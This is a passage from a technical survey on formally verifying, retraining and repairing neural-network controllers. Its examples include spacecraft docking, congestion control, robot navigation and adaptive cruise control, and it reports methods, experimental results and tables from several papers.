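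These methods need a highly accurate, deterministic model of the system in a specific format, and researchers have mostly demonstrated them on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Most also handle only requirements to reach one region while avoiding another. Manganaris and colleagues describe a method by Hashemi and colleagues (2023) that avoids this restriction. The method builds a network that maps each initial state to a number that measures how far the resulting run is from violating a formula in signal temporal logic. An ordinary verifier then checks whether that number can be negative.

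*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* treats disturbances as an opponent in a game. It calculates the states from which the system can stay safe, or reach its goal, whatever the opponent does. The traditional method divides the state space into a grid, so the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the spacecraft's four variables give 100 million points, while Aurora's 30 inputs would give 10⁶⁰.

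In their k-induction paper, Mandal and colleagues also report several failed attempts to verify the spacecraft with related methods. They could not find a forward sequence of sets that ended inside the docking region. They also tried working backwards from that region, but had difficulty calculating large enough sets of earlier states.

They also divided positions within 10 metres and velocities up to 1.6 metres per second into cells, and drew an arrow from one cell to another if the craft could move between them in one step. If the arrows formed no cycle and none led out of the grid, the craft would have to reach its goal. But they found cycles even after making the cells smaller, and from every cell some path led out of the grid. At least some of these paths were spurious. Each arrow requires only that *some* state in a cell can move to the next cell, so a path can combine steps that no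 single run could take in sequence. In one example, a craft heading for the target switches to a cell with the opposite velocity and flies away.

Switching to polar coordinates did not help either. It made the distance to the target a single variable and the progress requirement much simpler, but it also made the equations of motion highly non-linear. A tool for approximating these equations with linear pieces produced results too complex to use.

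### Lyapunov barrier certificates

Control engineers often prove such requirements with a single function over the states. A *Lyapunov function* keeps falling until the system settles at its goal, which proves that it arrives. A *barrier function* lies above a threshold in every unsafe state, and no run that starts below the threshold can cross it, which proves safety. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine the two for the docking task. Their certificate is a function V that, for some numbers α > β and ε > 0, meets three conditions:

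- V(s) ≤ β for every initial state s;
- V(s) ≥ α for every unsafe state s;
- V(s) − V(s′) ≥ ε for every state s outside the goal with V(s) ≤ β, where s′ is the state that follows s.

A run starts with V at or below β, and every step until the goal lowers V, so V never reaches α and the run never enters an unsafe state. V also has a lower limit, so it can't fall forever, and the run must reach the goal.

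V = −x is a simple certificate for the requirement that the toy network's output eventually stops being positive. V never exceeds 1, so β can be 1, and there are no unsafe states. While the output is positive, x rises by at least 1/10 at every step and V falls by the same amount. Since V cannot go below −1, it can fall at most 20 times. This again gives the limit of 21 states, but the check involves only one step, while k-induction needed ten copies of the network.

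The docking task also has a safety requirement. The craft's speed must stay below 0.2 metres per second plus a small allowance that grows with distance, so the limit is about 0.22 at 10 metres. Mandal and colleagues first trained controllers of several sizes by reward alone and simulated each from 4,000 random starting points. Controllers with two hidden layers of 16, 32, 64 or 200 units all docked every time, but they obeyed the speed limit in 30%, 5%, 100% and 92% of runs respectively, so a larger network was not reliably safer. Docking took 50 steps or more on average, too many to verify by linking copies of the network.

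Since nobody had a formula for V, they used a second neural network, with two hidden layers of 30 units, and trained it in a loop:

1. Reinforcement learning produces an initial controller with two hidden layers of 20 units.
2. Further training adjusts the controller and the certificate together, on sampled states, until none of these states violates a condition.
3. Marabou searches all states for a violation.
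4. If it finds one, the program adds several points near the counterexample to the training data and returns to step 2.

In step 2, a state where V should fall incurs the penalty

ReLU(δ + ε + V(s′) − V(s)),

which is zero only if V falls by at least ε plus a small margin δ. Zero penalty on all samples is not yet a proof. That takes an UNSAT answer in step 3. Adding several nearby points, rather than just the counterexample, discourages the networks from fitting that one point and failing right beside it. Researchers call this kind of loop *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*.

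Because the loop also changes the controller, any proof it finds applies to the new controller, not the original. If the loop finds no proof, we still don't know whether either controller is safe. The controller may be unsafe, the certificate network may be too small to represent a valid V, or training may have failed to find one.

Plain certificates rarely succeeded, so Mandal and colleagues introduced *filtering*. The program sets V to −10 throughout the goal and to 1.2 throughout the unsafe region, and uses the network only for the remaining states. With α just above 1, the condition on unsafe states holds automatically. Training also no longer has to correct a network that starts with high values at the goal. The solver still has to prove that no step from a state with V ≤ β enters the unsafe region, and that each such step either lowers V by ε or enters the goal.

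The two versions were compared on squares of starting positions around the target, with five attempts per square and 12 hours per attempt. A square with positions from −2 to 2 metres in each direction is written [−2, 2].

| Certificate | Starting square | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| plain | [−1, 1] | 1 of 5 |
| plain | [−2, 2] and larger | none |
| filtered | [−2, 2] | 5 of 5 |
| filtered | [−3, 3] | 2 of 5 |
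| filtered | [−4, 4] and [−5, 5] | none |

To cover larger squares, they trained several controllers, each with its own certificate. The innermost controller steers the craft to the target. Each of the others only has to bring the craft into the region covered by the next certificate inwards. A simple rule switches between the controllers. With five controllers, the proof for [−11, 11] took about 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five attempts at each stage. Using the average time for the last stage instead brings the total to about 7.7 hours.

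Even 11 metres is far less than the 150 metres of the original task. The proof also gives no useful deadline for docking. It guarantees only that V falls by at least 10⁻⁷ per step, so V could take 110 million steps to fall from 1 to −10. In simulation, docking takes about 50 steps. But unlike the k-induction result, the certificate proves that the craft docks and obeys the speed limit on the way, within the model of its motion.

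### How much each method must know about the environment

The four methods differ most in the model they need:

| Method | Model of the environment | What to try if the proof fails |
|---|---|---|
| k-induction | a transition relation, which may be loose | a larger k or a tighter model |
| invariant | the same, but only for one step | a different condition |
| reachability | accurate equations and a known starting region | shapes that fit the sets more closely |
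| certificate | equations for one step, in a form the solver accepts | more training, a larger certificate or smaller regions |

The transition relation for Aurora specifies little more than that the history shifts by one entry. It does not describe how loss or delay responds to the sending rate. This is enough for k-induction because the requirement assumes that the network conditions persist, so the proof needs only a model of how the controller reacts to them. The k-induction proof for the docking spacecraft also used the equations of motion, because whether the craft arrives depends on how it moves.

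To prove that V falls at every step from every state, a solver needs a formula for the next state. Manganaris and colleagues list not needing an explicit model as an advantage of certificates, but this is true only of training, which can use recorded runs.

Some recent work accepts a weaker guarantee to avoid needing a model. In Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a neural network can replace the grid and learn from simulated experience which states are safe. This approach needs no equations of motion, but it takes a large amount of simulated experience and gives only an approximate result. Manganaris and colleagues cite uses of it up to 2025 for collision avoidance in more complex robot navigation tasks. They expect further progress to come from similar trade-offs, including guarantees that hold only with a certain probability.

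The size and type of the network also limit what can be verified. Many verification tools still accept only feedforward networks of modest depth with activation functions such as ReLU. Robot controllers increasingly use transformers, the type of network behind language models, or diffusion models, which produce an action by gradually removing noise. In their 2026 survey, Manganaris and colleagues describe attempts to extend reachability analysis to these networks as initial efforts.

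## Using counterexamples to retrain, redesign or choose a network

If a controller fails a check, its developer can train the network for longer, redesign it, use the verifier during training, or choose another network. Each option leads to a different network, so proofs about the old one no longer apply and the developer has to repeat every check.

### Training for longer

Eliyahu and colleagues propose using formal requirements as acceptance tests, like the fixed list of checks that software teams often make a program pass before release. The verifier checks the network at intervals during training, and training can stop once the network meets every requirement. They tried this on Aurora, trained for seven episodes, and Pensieve, trained for ten.

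After the first episode, Aurora already met the requirements not to hold its rate constant forever on an excellent network and not to hold or raise its rate forever under heavy loss. whiRL also found no violation of these two requirements in the finished controller. Aurora failed the other two at every check. Pensieve also learned very early to avoid high bitrates on very poor connections, the requirement it still met at the end.

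More training of the same kind would therefore probably not have removed the counterexamples. Eliyahu and colleagues again suspect the reward, which heavily penalizes a few specific events. But the training conditions could also be responsible, since a network rarely trained on perfectly steady connections has little chance to learn to handle them, whatever the reward. Separating the two explanations would require changing the reward while keeping the simulated connections the same, and then doing the reverse, but the whiRL experiments did neither.

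A yes-or-no verdict can also hide gradual progress, because a controller fails the check whether it makes the wrong choice in most of a region or only in a tiny corner. The breakpoint search described earlier, which finds the value at which a requirement starts to fail, would show whether training is moving in the right direction.

### Training on the counterexamples themselves

A counterexample for a controller trained by reinforcement learning is an unlabeled state, unlike a misclassified picture, which a developer can add to an image classifier's training data with the correct label. To retrain the controller, the developer can start training runs in that state, so that the controller learns from the consequences of its action, or add a penalty for the forbidden action.

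Starting training runs from a counterexample helps only if the forbidden action earns less reward than the right one. When the cluster is full, DeepRM gets the same reward for picking a job that doesn't fit as for waiting, so it could train on this counterexample indefinitely without learning to wait. A penalty for picking such a job would solve this, but the developer would have to decide how large to make it relative to the rest of the reward.

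Eliyahu and colleagues left such training to future work. Most of the evidence comes from controllers trained together with a certificate, as in the spacecraft docking study. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar loop for barrier functions. The program adds each counterexample to one of two training sets, depending on which condition it violates, and resumes training from the previous values. The loop ends when the verifier finds no more violations, or fails if a preset time runs out first.

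Counterexamples alone may not be enough to train a controller that can be verified. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) tested its training method with parts removed, on a cart that balances a pole and a simulated quadrotor. One version trained on counterexamples and gradually enlarged the training region, but skipped the initial stage, which estimates the states from which the controller can reach its goal. It produced no controller that the verifier could prove correct. A version that kept both stages but sampled states at random also failed. Counterexamples seem to work better for correcting a controller that is nearly right than for producing one.

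Finding counterexamples with a complete verifier can take hours, which is too slow for every training step. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) therefore uses projected gradient descent during training, a fast search that repeatedly moves an input in the direction that makes the violation worse. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN then checks the trained result. If the fast search finds no violations, that is a reason to start the proof, but the proof is still necessary because the search can miss some.

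### Changing the inputs and the architecture

Redesigning a network can rule out some faults completely, because its output can't depend on information it doesn't receive. For example, if DeepRM received no colours, colours could not trigger the bad decisions that Kazak and colleagues found.

For each resource, DeepRM receives a grid of 10 units by 20 time steps, or 200 numbers. The units are interchangeable, so a count of the busy units at each time step, 20 numbers in all, would describe the free capacity equally well. Each level of use would then have one description instead of infinitely many.

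Pensieve's redundant inputs cause a different problem. Its past throughputs and download times are linked, which forced Kazak and colleagues to split each check into 160 queries. Without the eight download times, Pensieve would have 17 inputs instead of 25, and one query could cover a whole range of throughput histories. The network would lose some information about the sizes of past chunks, and neither verification study measured how much this would reduce its reward. Removing the download times would make it easier to prove that a corrected network makes the right choice, but it would not correct any wrong choices by itself.

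The choice of activation function has a similar effect. Kazak and colleagues and Eliyahu and colleagues both recommend functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, because many verifiers support them. *BernBRS* (2026) instead uses Bernstein polynomials, whose coefficients directly bound their output. Its controller for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has 17 inputs, 128 hidden units and 6 outputs. It was trained by reinforcement learning for a million steps, with Bernstein polynomials in place of the usual hyperbolic tangents. The verifier could then analyse the trained controller itself rather than a simpler copy.

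None of these examples is a redesign made in response to a counterexample and then verified. The Verily and whiRL papers recommend such changes but do not make them. They did retrain Custard and Aurora with ReLU, but only so that the solver could accept the networks.

Mandal and colleagues redesigned a spacecraft docking controller that had failed the progress requirement, and the solver proved that the new one met it. This shows that redesign can work, but they changed the inputs, reward, network and starting distance together, and the shorter distance made the task easier, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

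### Trainify: finer distinctions where a check fails

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) makes verification part of the training cycle. It adapts *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, a standard model-checking technique that starts with a coarse model of the system and adds detail where a check fails. In Trainify, the controller also works with the coarse model.

Their running example is a car in a valley that has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The state consists of the car's position and velocity.

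1. **Divide the states into boxes.** Each box, called an *abstract state*, covers a range of positions and a range of velocities. The network receives the ends of both ranges, so it has four inputs instead of two, and it gives the same action for every state in the box.
2. **Train.** An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the network. The simulator still follows the car's exact position and velocity, but the network sees only the current box.
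3. **Build a graph.** For each box, the tool calculates a range that contains every possible next state, and draws an arrow to every box that overlaps this range.
4. **Check the requirements.** A model checker determines whether each requirement holds on every path through the graph.
5. **Refine.** If a requirement fails, the tool halves the boxes where it fails and returns to step 2.

For example, take the box with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02, and suppose that the network chooses an action of 0.001. The next position is the sum of position and velocity, so it lies between 0 and 0.22. The next velocity is

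v + 0.001 − 0.0025 · cos(3p),

where p is the position and v the velocity. It lies between −0.0015 and about 0.0189. The paper prints a range from −0.0035 to 0.0165, which leaves out some velocities that the car can reach. This looks like a slip in the example, but it matters in principle, because the proof is valid only if the arrows cover every possible next state.

Suppose the requirement that the car eventually reaches the hilltop fails in this box. The tool splits the box in two, with positions from 0 to 0.1 in one half and from 0.1 to 0.2 in the other. It doesn't split the velocity range because the requirement doesn't mention velocity. Halving every range would produce 2ⁿ new boxes in a system with n variables.

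The graph is an over-approximation, so a counterexample may be spurious. Standard abstraction refinement checks for this before changing the model, but Trainify does not, because one can't determine from a box which of its states a real run could reach. Trainify refines the box and retrains whether or not the counterexample is real. Jin and colleagues accept the extra rounds of training that result.

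Trainify's controller takes the same action everywhere in a box, which removes one source of the spurious paths that made the spacecraft team's division into cells fail. But a path through the graph may still combine steps that no single run could take.

Jin and colleagues tested the tool on six control tasks: the car, a pendulum that has to swing upright, a cart that balances a pole, a cart with a rotating arm, and two small non-linear systems. They ran 16 checks with different network sizes and requirements, and the tool proved the requirement in all of them. Simulations found no violations either.

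The team also trained conventional controllers for the same tasks and checked them with Verisig 2.0, a reachability tool. It proved 8 of the 16 requirements, was inconclusive on two and did not support the other six. The comparison therefore partly reflects which requirements Verisig supports. Simulation provides more direct evidence that the controllers differ, since the conventional ones violated their requirements in 3 of the 16 cases.

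Trainify's verification time hardly depends on network size, because the tool only runs the network once for each box and does not analyse its weights. The table gives average times in seconds. Trainify's times are for a single round, and it may need several rounds.

| Task | Hidden layers | Trainify | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| car in a valley, reach the hilltop | 2 × 16 | 26.8 | 45.5 |
| car in a valley, reach the hilltop | 2 × 200 | 29.1 | 3,709 |
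| first small system, reach the target | 2 × 20 | 89 | 4.6 |
| first small system, reach the target | 2 × 100 | 66 | 28.2 |
| cart with rotating arm, stay in range | 3 × 100 | 1,132 | 1,271 |
| cart with rotating arm, stay in range | 3 × 200 | 1,242 | 6,829 |

Of ten networks that received only boxes as input, four earned slightly more reward than their conventional counterparts, four earned the same and two earned slightly less. They were also less affected by small measurement errors, because a slightly wrong reading often falls into the same box as the correct one.

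The number of boxes limits the method to systems with few variables. Dividing each of Pensieve's 25 inputs into just two ranges would produce more than 33 million boxes. Trainify also needs equations that give the next state, which nobody has for an Internet connection.

Refinement also leaves the reward unchanged. Using a counterexample to split a box lets the controller choose different actions for states it previously treated alike. This is enough if the controller failed because those states need different actions, but it won't help if the reward favours the forbidden behaviour.

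### Canopy: verifier feedback in the reward

The congestion controller Canopy, first called C3, addresses that second problem by adding the verifier's result to the reward. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) builds it on Orca, whose network adjusts TCP's window, the limit on how much data may be in transit. The new window is 2²ᵃ times TCP's, where a is the network's output, between −1 and 1, so the network can shrink the window to as little as a quarter of its size or enlarge it up to four times.

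Orca sometimes adjusted TCP's window badly. In one test, the delay was low and TCP's proposed window was above 100, but Orca repeatedly cut it to less than 50, which left capacity unused. Random errors of up to 5% in the measured delay could also make Orca keep the window far too small.

Yang and colleagues wrote a performance requirement with two parts and a separate robustness requirement:

- if the recent delays have all been high, the window must not grow;
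- if the recent delays have all been low, the window must not shrink;
- an error of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

At each training step, the verifier calculates a range that contains every window change the network could produce for the delays in question. A plain verdict would provide little guidance, because an untrained network fails almost every time. The verifier therefore returns the share of the range that the requirement allows. If the window must not shrink and the possible changes run from −10 to 30, the score is 30/40, or 0.75. Training then maximises

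(1 − λ) · ordinary reward + λ · verifier's score,

with λ = 0.25 in the main experiments.

The score is zero whenever the whole range is forbidden, whether the changes run from −2 to −1 or from −200 to −100. If two networks both score zero, the score therefore doesn't show which is closer to meeting the requirement.

Yang and colleagues tested the controllers on 18 artificial and four recorded network traces. At every step, the verifier divided the relevant range of delays into 50 parts and tried to prove the requirement for each. It proved the high-delay requirement for all 50 parts in 50% to 66% of steps, depending on the type of trace and the amount of buffering, and the low-delay requirement in 62% to 71%. These shares were 1.8 to 6.5 times Orca's. A separate version trained for robustness passed in 44% to 70% of steps, compared with less than 5% for Orca.

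With large network buffers, the controller also had a 95th-percentile delay 29% to 78% lower than Orca's, while using a comparable share of the available capacity.

These figures do not prove that the controller meets its requirements. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training only encourages the controller to meet them. Because the score is one term in a sum, higher throughput can offset a lower score. The certificates also do not cover all network conditions, since the verifier varies the delay but keeps the other inputs at their current values. A step without a certificate isn't necessarily a violation, because the calculated range may include changes that the controller would never make.

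Canopy's training algorithm treats the verifier's score like any other reward and finds by trial and error which changes raise it. *Certified training* uses the bounds more directly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that this verifier's bounds are differentiable, so a program can calculate how each weight affects the worst case and adjust the weights accordingly. The program also divides the input region into smaller pieces during training, which makes the bounds tighter and counterexamples easier to find. The tutorial recommends keeping a penalty for counterexamples as an extra safeguard.

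### Choosing among trained networks

Repeating training with different random starting values produces different networks, so a developer can train many, check each one and keep those that pass. Amir, Corsi and colleagues did this in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map.

The robot has seven distance sensors spaced 30 degrees apart. Its network has two hidden layers of 16 units. The network receives the sensor readings and the target's direction and distance, then chooses whether to move forward, turn left or turn right. The team trained 780 networks, 260 with each of three common algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO). All of the networks reached the target in at least 96% of training runs, so success rates gave little reason to prefer one over another.

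Three requirements concern collisions. The robot must not move forward when it could instead turn away from an obstacle directly ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right. The other three concern endless turning on the spot, alternately left and right or in full circles to one side.

Each turn is 30 degrees, the same as the angle between sensors, so it shifts six of the seven readings by one place and adds one new reading. The team could therefore link successive states without a map of the surroundings. A full circle takes 12 turns, so queries about full circles needed 12 copies of the network.

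The table shows how many of the 260 networks from each algorithm violated each requirement:

| Violation | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| collision straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| collision on the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| collision on the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| endless alternating turns | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| endless circles to the left | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| endless circles to the right | 56 | 120 | 30 |

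The numbers for full circles may be too low, because 9.6% of all queries reached the 12-hour limit and all of these queries concerned full circles. In total, 752 networks violated at least one collision requirement and 778 violated at least one of the six requirements. Only two networks passed the filter, both trained with PPO.

The reward subtracted 1 for each collision and added 1 for reaching the target, so the violations can't all be due to a reward that left out the unwanted behavior. They more likely occur in combinations of sensor readings that the robot rarely encountered in training. Aurora's failures, too, may not be due to the reward alone.

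The team reproduced some of the collisions and loops on a physical robot. It also compared the verifier with a gradient-based search, which is much faster but can miss violations. The verifier found 2,126 collision violations, and the search found 1,421. A developer who relied on the search could have kept networks that the verifier would have rejected.

A safe network may still perform poorly, for example by staying so far from obstacles that it can't reach a target near a wall. Amir and colleagues therefore used binary search between 18 centimetres and 1 metre to find how far away an obstacle straight ahead has to be before the network will move forward. One of the two remaining networks needed twice as much distance as the other, so it would usually take longer paths.

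Selection leaves the networks unchanged and requires no new training method, but it works only if the pool contains a good network. A team that had used only DDQN or Reinforce would have had no networks left. Like any other method, selection also misses faults that the requirements don't cover. A robot that passes all six checks could still drive in wide circles, because the loop requirements cover only turning on the spot.

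### Whether fixing one counterexample creates another

Any change to a network's weights can affect its behaviour in many states, so training that removes one violation may introduce another. The robot study provides indirect evidence of this. For each algorithm, the team had 52 series of five networks, each series saved at successive stages of training from one random starting point. They found 21 cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO in which a network met one of the two full-circle requirements but a later network in the same series did not. PPO is designed to limit how much each update changes the network.

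The results show that ordinary training updates can undo good behaviour, although these networks were not trained on counterexamples. A network that passed an acceptance test halfway through training may fail it at the end, so developers should save the version that passed or check the final version again.

One way to prevent old violations from returning is to keep every counterexample as a permanent condition. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) analyses a loop that does this. In each round, the program looks for the best-performing weights that satisfy the requirement on all counterexamples so far. The verifier then searches for a new counterexample. If there is none, the loop ends with a network that meets the requirement everywhere.

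Old counterexamples can't return in this loop, but new ones might keep appearing forever. Boetius and colleagues studied when the loop is certain to end:

| What the program corrects | Counterexample used | Certain to end? |
|---|---|---|
| linear model, bounded inputs | worst violation | yes |
| single ReLU unit, bounded inputs | worst violation | yes |
| neural network, unbounded inputs | worst violation | no |
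| neural network, bounded inputs | worst violation | unknown |
| any of these | any violation | no |

The first two results assume linear requirements, so a worst violation can always be found at a corner of the input region. A region has finitely many corners, and each can appear as a counterexample only once, so the number of counterexamples is finite. This argument fails for a neural network with several layers, because the worst violation can lie anywhere in the region and can move when the weights change.

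The last row matters in practice because most verifiers stop at the first violation they find. Boetius and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that computes w − x, where w is its only weight. The output must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, and w should be as close to zero as possible, so the correct solution is w = 1.

The program starts with w = 0. If the verifier returns the worst violation, x = 1, the program sets w to 1 and the loop ends. If the verifier instead returns 1/6, which is also a violation, the program sets w to 1/6, and the next counterexamples might be 1/4, 3/10 and 1/3. Each correction is valid, but if the sequence continues, w approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1.

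Verifiers are rarely this unhelpful in practice. Boetius and colleagues ran the loop on image classifiers, aircraft collision-avoidance networks and several smaller models. It usually succeeded even with a verifier that stopped at the first violation. For the image and aircraft networks, this was mostly faster than searching for the worst violation, because each round took less time, even though the loop needed more rounds. Boetius and colleagues saved more time on the image network by running a fast incomplete search first and using the verifier only when that search found nothing. They do not know why the loop ends so reliably in practice.

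None of these experiments used reward to continue training a controller. In the loop they tested, every counterexample becomes a condition that the new weights must satisfy. In reinforcement learning, it usually becomes one more experience or penalty, which later updates can outweigh, so the guarantee that old violations stay fixed doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning. Trainify doesn't have this guarantee either. Jin and colleagues prove that a positive verdict is correct, but not that their cycle of training and refinement will reach one.

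No loop can succeed if no suitable network exists, for example because two requirements contradict each other or the network is too small to meet them all. Developers can't tell from a long series of counterexamples whether this is the case or the next round would succeed. They therefore have to set a time limit, as the barrier-function study did, and decide in advance what to do with a controller that still fails when time runs out.

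## Repairing a trained controller without retraining it

Because retraining can cause new faults elsewhere, some methods *repair* the controller instead, which means changing only the faulty behaviour. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland et al., 2023) gives the example of a care robot that has to reach a patient's bed soon after an alarm. The robot succeeds from almost everywhere in the home, but wastes time if it starts in the kitchen. A repair should correct the runs that start in the kitchen without making the robot late when it starts in the living room.

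### Why correcting the last action often fails

A controller can make the decisive mistake many steps before anything goes wrong. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, test their repair method on a simple model of adaptive cruise control, in which a car must not hit the car ahead. The state consists of the gap p in metres and the relative velocity v, which is negative while the gap is shrinking. Every tenth of a second, the controller chooses a relative acceleration a between −100 and 100 metres per second squared, where positive values mean braking. The next state is

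p′ = p + 0.1v + 0.005a

v′ = v + 0.1a

The strongest braking is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so stopping distances are far shorter than on a real road.

Suppose the gap is 20 metres and shrinks by 60 metres per second, and the controller coasts (a = 0). The gap falls to 14, 8 and 2 metres, and in the fourth step the cars collide. This table shows what happens if the car starts braking fully at each of these points:

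| Gap when braking starts | Gap after each further step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.5, 10, 6.5, 4, 2.5, 2 | stops closing, 2 metres left |
| 14 | 8.5, 4, 0.5, −2 | collision |
| 8 | 2.5, −2 | collision |
| 2 | −3.5 | collision |

Forbidding the last action before the collision does not prevent it, because at 2 metres every other action also leads to a collision. At 14 metres the car could coast for two more steps without hitting anything, but the crash is already unavoidable, so the controller has to act differently at 20 metres.

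The *losing set* contains the states from which no available action can prevent an eventual violation. In this model, full braking needs v²/200 metres to stop the gap from shrinking, which is 18 metres at 60 metres per second. A closing car with no more than that distance left is in the losing set. An engineer who knows this boundary can repair the controller one decision at a time, by forbidding every action that leads across it. But few systems have such a simple formula, and no algorithm can calculate the exact losing set for every system that combines continuous motion with discrete decisions.

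### Searching backwards for a safe action

Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, can find where to intervene without knowing the losing set in advance. Like Trainify, it works with controllers that take the same action everywhere in a box of states, here called a cell. ReachECO proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with boxes that cover all initial states and calculates boxes that contain every possible next state. It splits these at the cell borders, so that a single action applies to each. It also encloses the states that the system passes through between two decisions.
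2. If a box could reach an unsafe state in the next step, or a region that the tool already knows to be losing, the tool looks for a different action that avoids this.
3. If it finds none, it goes back one step, to the box that led to the failing one, and looks for actions that keep the system safe for two steps. If that fails too, it goes back again and requires three safe steps, and so on. One action can lead to several boxes, and the tool needs a safe continuation from each.
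4. When a search succeeds, the tool records the actions that work in each cell, including alternatives. This record is a constraint on the repaired controller.
5. A constraint solver picks one action per cell so that all the constraints hold, and prefers actions close to the original ones.
6. The forward calculation resumes from the earliest step that the change affects.

The process ends successfully when the forward calculation produces no new states or reaches a preset number of steps. If a search fails even at the initial states, the tool returns "unknown".

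In the braking example, suppose the controller coasts whenever the gap is closing faster than 55 metres per second, and otherwise brakes fully until the speeds match. The forward calculation finds the collision after the 2-metre state. No action at 2 metres is safe for one step, and no action at 8 metres is safe for two. At 14 metres, full braking is safe for three steps, so the tool changes the action there and resumes.

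The car now arrives at a gap of 0.5 metres, still closing at 30 metres per second, and crashes one step later than before. This time the search goes back past 14 metres, because no action there is safe for four steps. At 20 metres, full braking is safe for five steps, and the car ends up 2 metres behind the other car. The repaired controller no longer reaches the state at 14 metres, so the tool removes its earlier change there, leaving only one cell with a new action.

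ReachECO can also learn parts of the losing set as it runs. If every allowed action from a box leads entirely into unsafe or known losing states, the box is losing too, and later searches can stop there. On cruise control with gaps of up to 30 metres, this reduced the average time for repair and verification from 163 to 29 seconds. Giving the tool the exact losing set reduced the average to 3 seconds.

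### When two repairs conflict

Separate searches can produce different actions for the same cell. For example, two groups of runs might pass through the same cell on the way to an obstacle, and one group might have to steer left while the other has to steer right. Each search succeeds by itself, but the controller has only one action for the cell.

Recording alternatives helps, because the constraint solver may find a combination that suits both groups. If it doesn't, the tool moves a conflicting constraint back another step, so that the controller can act before the runs enter the shared cell. A constraint that already starts at an initial state cannot move back, so the tool keeps it and may discard an older one that starts later. If constraints from the initial states conflict with one another, the tool returns "unknown".

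### A patch for the controller's circuit

Kresse and colleagues used *differentiable weightless controllers*. Reinforcement learning gradually adjusts their parameters, as it does for a neural network, but the finished controller is a digital circuit. It compares each input with a series of thresholds, passes the results through small lookup tables, and counts the 1s in the tables' output to select an action.

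The threshold comparisons already show which cell the state is in. The patch combines them into one check per repaired cell. When a check succeeds, the patch reads a correction from a small memory, and the circuit adds it to its count before selecting the action. In all other cells the correction is zero, so the controller's output is unchanged. The patch runs alongside the original circuit and adds no delay.

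Other requirements are easier to recheck after this kind of repair than after retraining. If the developer has already proved a requirement about single decisions, only the repaired cells need checking again. For a requirement about whole runs, checking those cells is not enough, because a new action in one cell can send the system into cells it never visited before, where the unchanged actions may be bad. ReachECO therefore rechecks its own safety requirement, but the developer has to recheck any others.

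### What Kresse and colleagues prove

*Soundness* means that a positive result is correct. If ReachECO returns a controller certified for T steps, no run from the initial states becomes unsafe within T steps. If the forward calculation also stopped producing new states, no run ever becomes unsafe. For tasks with a goal, the guarantee ends when the system reaches it. The proof requires that the calculated boxes contain every state the system can reach.

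*Termination* means that the tool always stops with either a certified controller or "unknown". This requires a finite number of cells, actions and steps, and a constraint solver that finds a solution to all the constraints whenever one exists. With finitely many cells and actions, there are only finitely many controllers, and each failure adds a constraint that rules out the current one, so the tool eventually stops. Retraining on counterexamples has no such guarantee in general.

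*Completeness* has more conditions. ReachECO returns a certified controller if the search tries every available action and some choice of actions for the existing cells would pass the same reachability analysis for T steps without entering any region the tool has marked as losing. An "unknown" result does not prove that repair is impossible, because the second condition refers to the analysis and not to the real system. A safe controller might need smaller cells, or the analysis might be too imprecise to prove it safe.

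The experiments tried only some of the possible actions. For cruise control, the search used either 11 actions or only full braking. For docking, a simple backup controller proposed the action. A weaker theorem covers such restricted searches, but only if they include the actions of some controller that would pass.

### Cruise control, docking and a car among obstacles

ReachECO certified every controller in the three experiments. For cruise control, the table shows averages over five controllers, with the exact losing set available to the tool. The times include verification.

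| Task | Cells changed | Reward before | Reward after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cruise control | 91 | 2,434 | 3,861 | 2 seconds |
| docking, controller 1 | 5 | 3.066 | 3.066 | 15 minutes |
| docking, controller 2 | 0 | 2.994 | 2.994 | 23 minutes |
| docking, controller 3 | 3,309 | 3.003 | 3.060 | 65 minutes |
| car among obstacles | 39 | not reported | not reported | 42 seconds |

The original cruise controllers collided in 12% to 33% of simulated runs, and after repair there were no collisions. Reward rose because each collision had subtracted 2,000 points, far more than the extra braking did. Since the original controllers failed so often, these results don't show how much reward a controller that rarely fails would lose through repair.

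When collision was the only condition specified as unsafe, the tool still certified all five cruise controllers for gaps of up to 100 metres. This took 19 seconds and changed 153 cells on average, but the search considered only full braking. Searching over 11 actions was infeasible because the search had to look at least 11 steps ahead, and 11 steps already give about 285 billion action sequences. Full braking is an obvious candidate for avoiding a rear-end collision, but other tasks may have no action that is almost always safe.

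For the same docking task, speed limit and goal, Mandal and colleagues' certificates covered positions up to 11 metres from the target in each direction. Kresse and colleagues proved docking from positions on one side of the target, 70 to 120 metres away along both axes. Their proof followed the sets of states for more than 850 steps. Only the third controller had broken the speed limit in simulated runs from this region, and it did so in about 24% of them.

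Its repair changed less than 0.001% of the cells in the state space, but the patch nearly doubled the size of the circuit because it needed about 6,400 lookup tables, almost as many as the controller itself.

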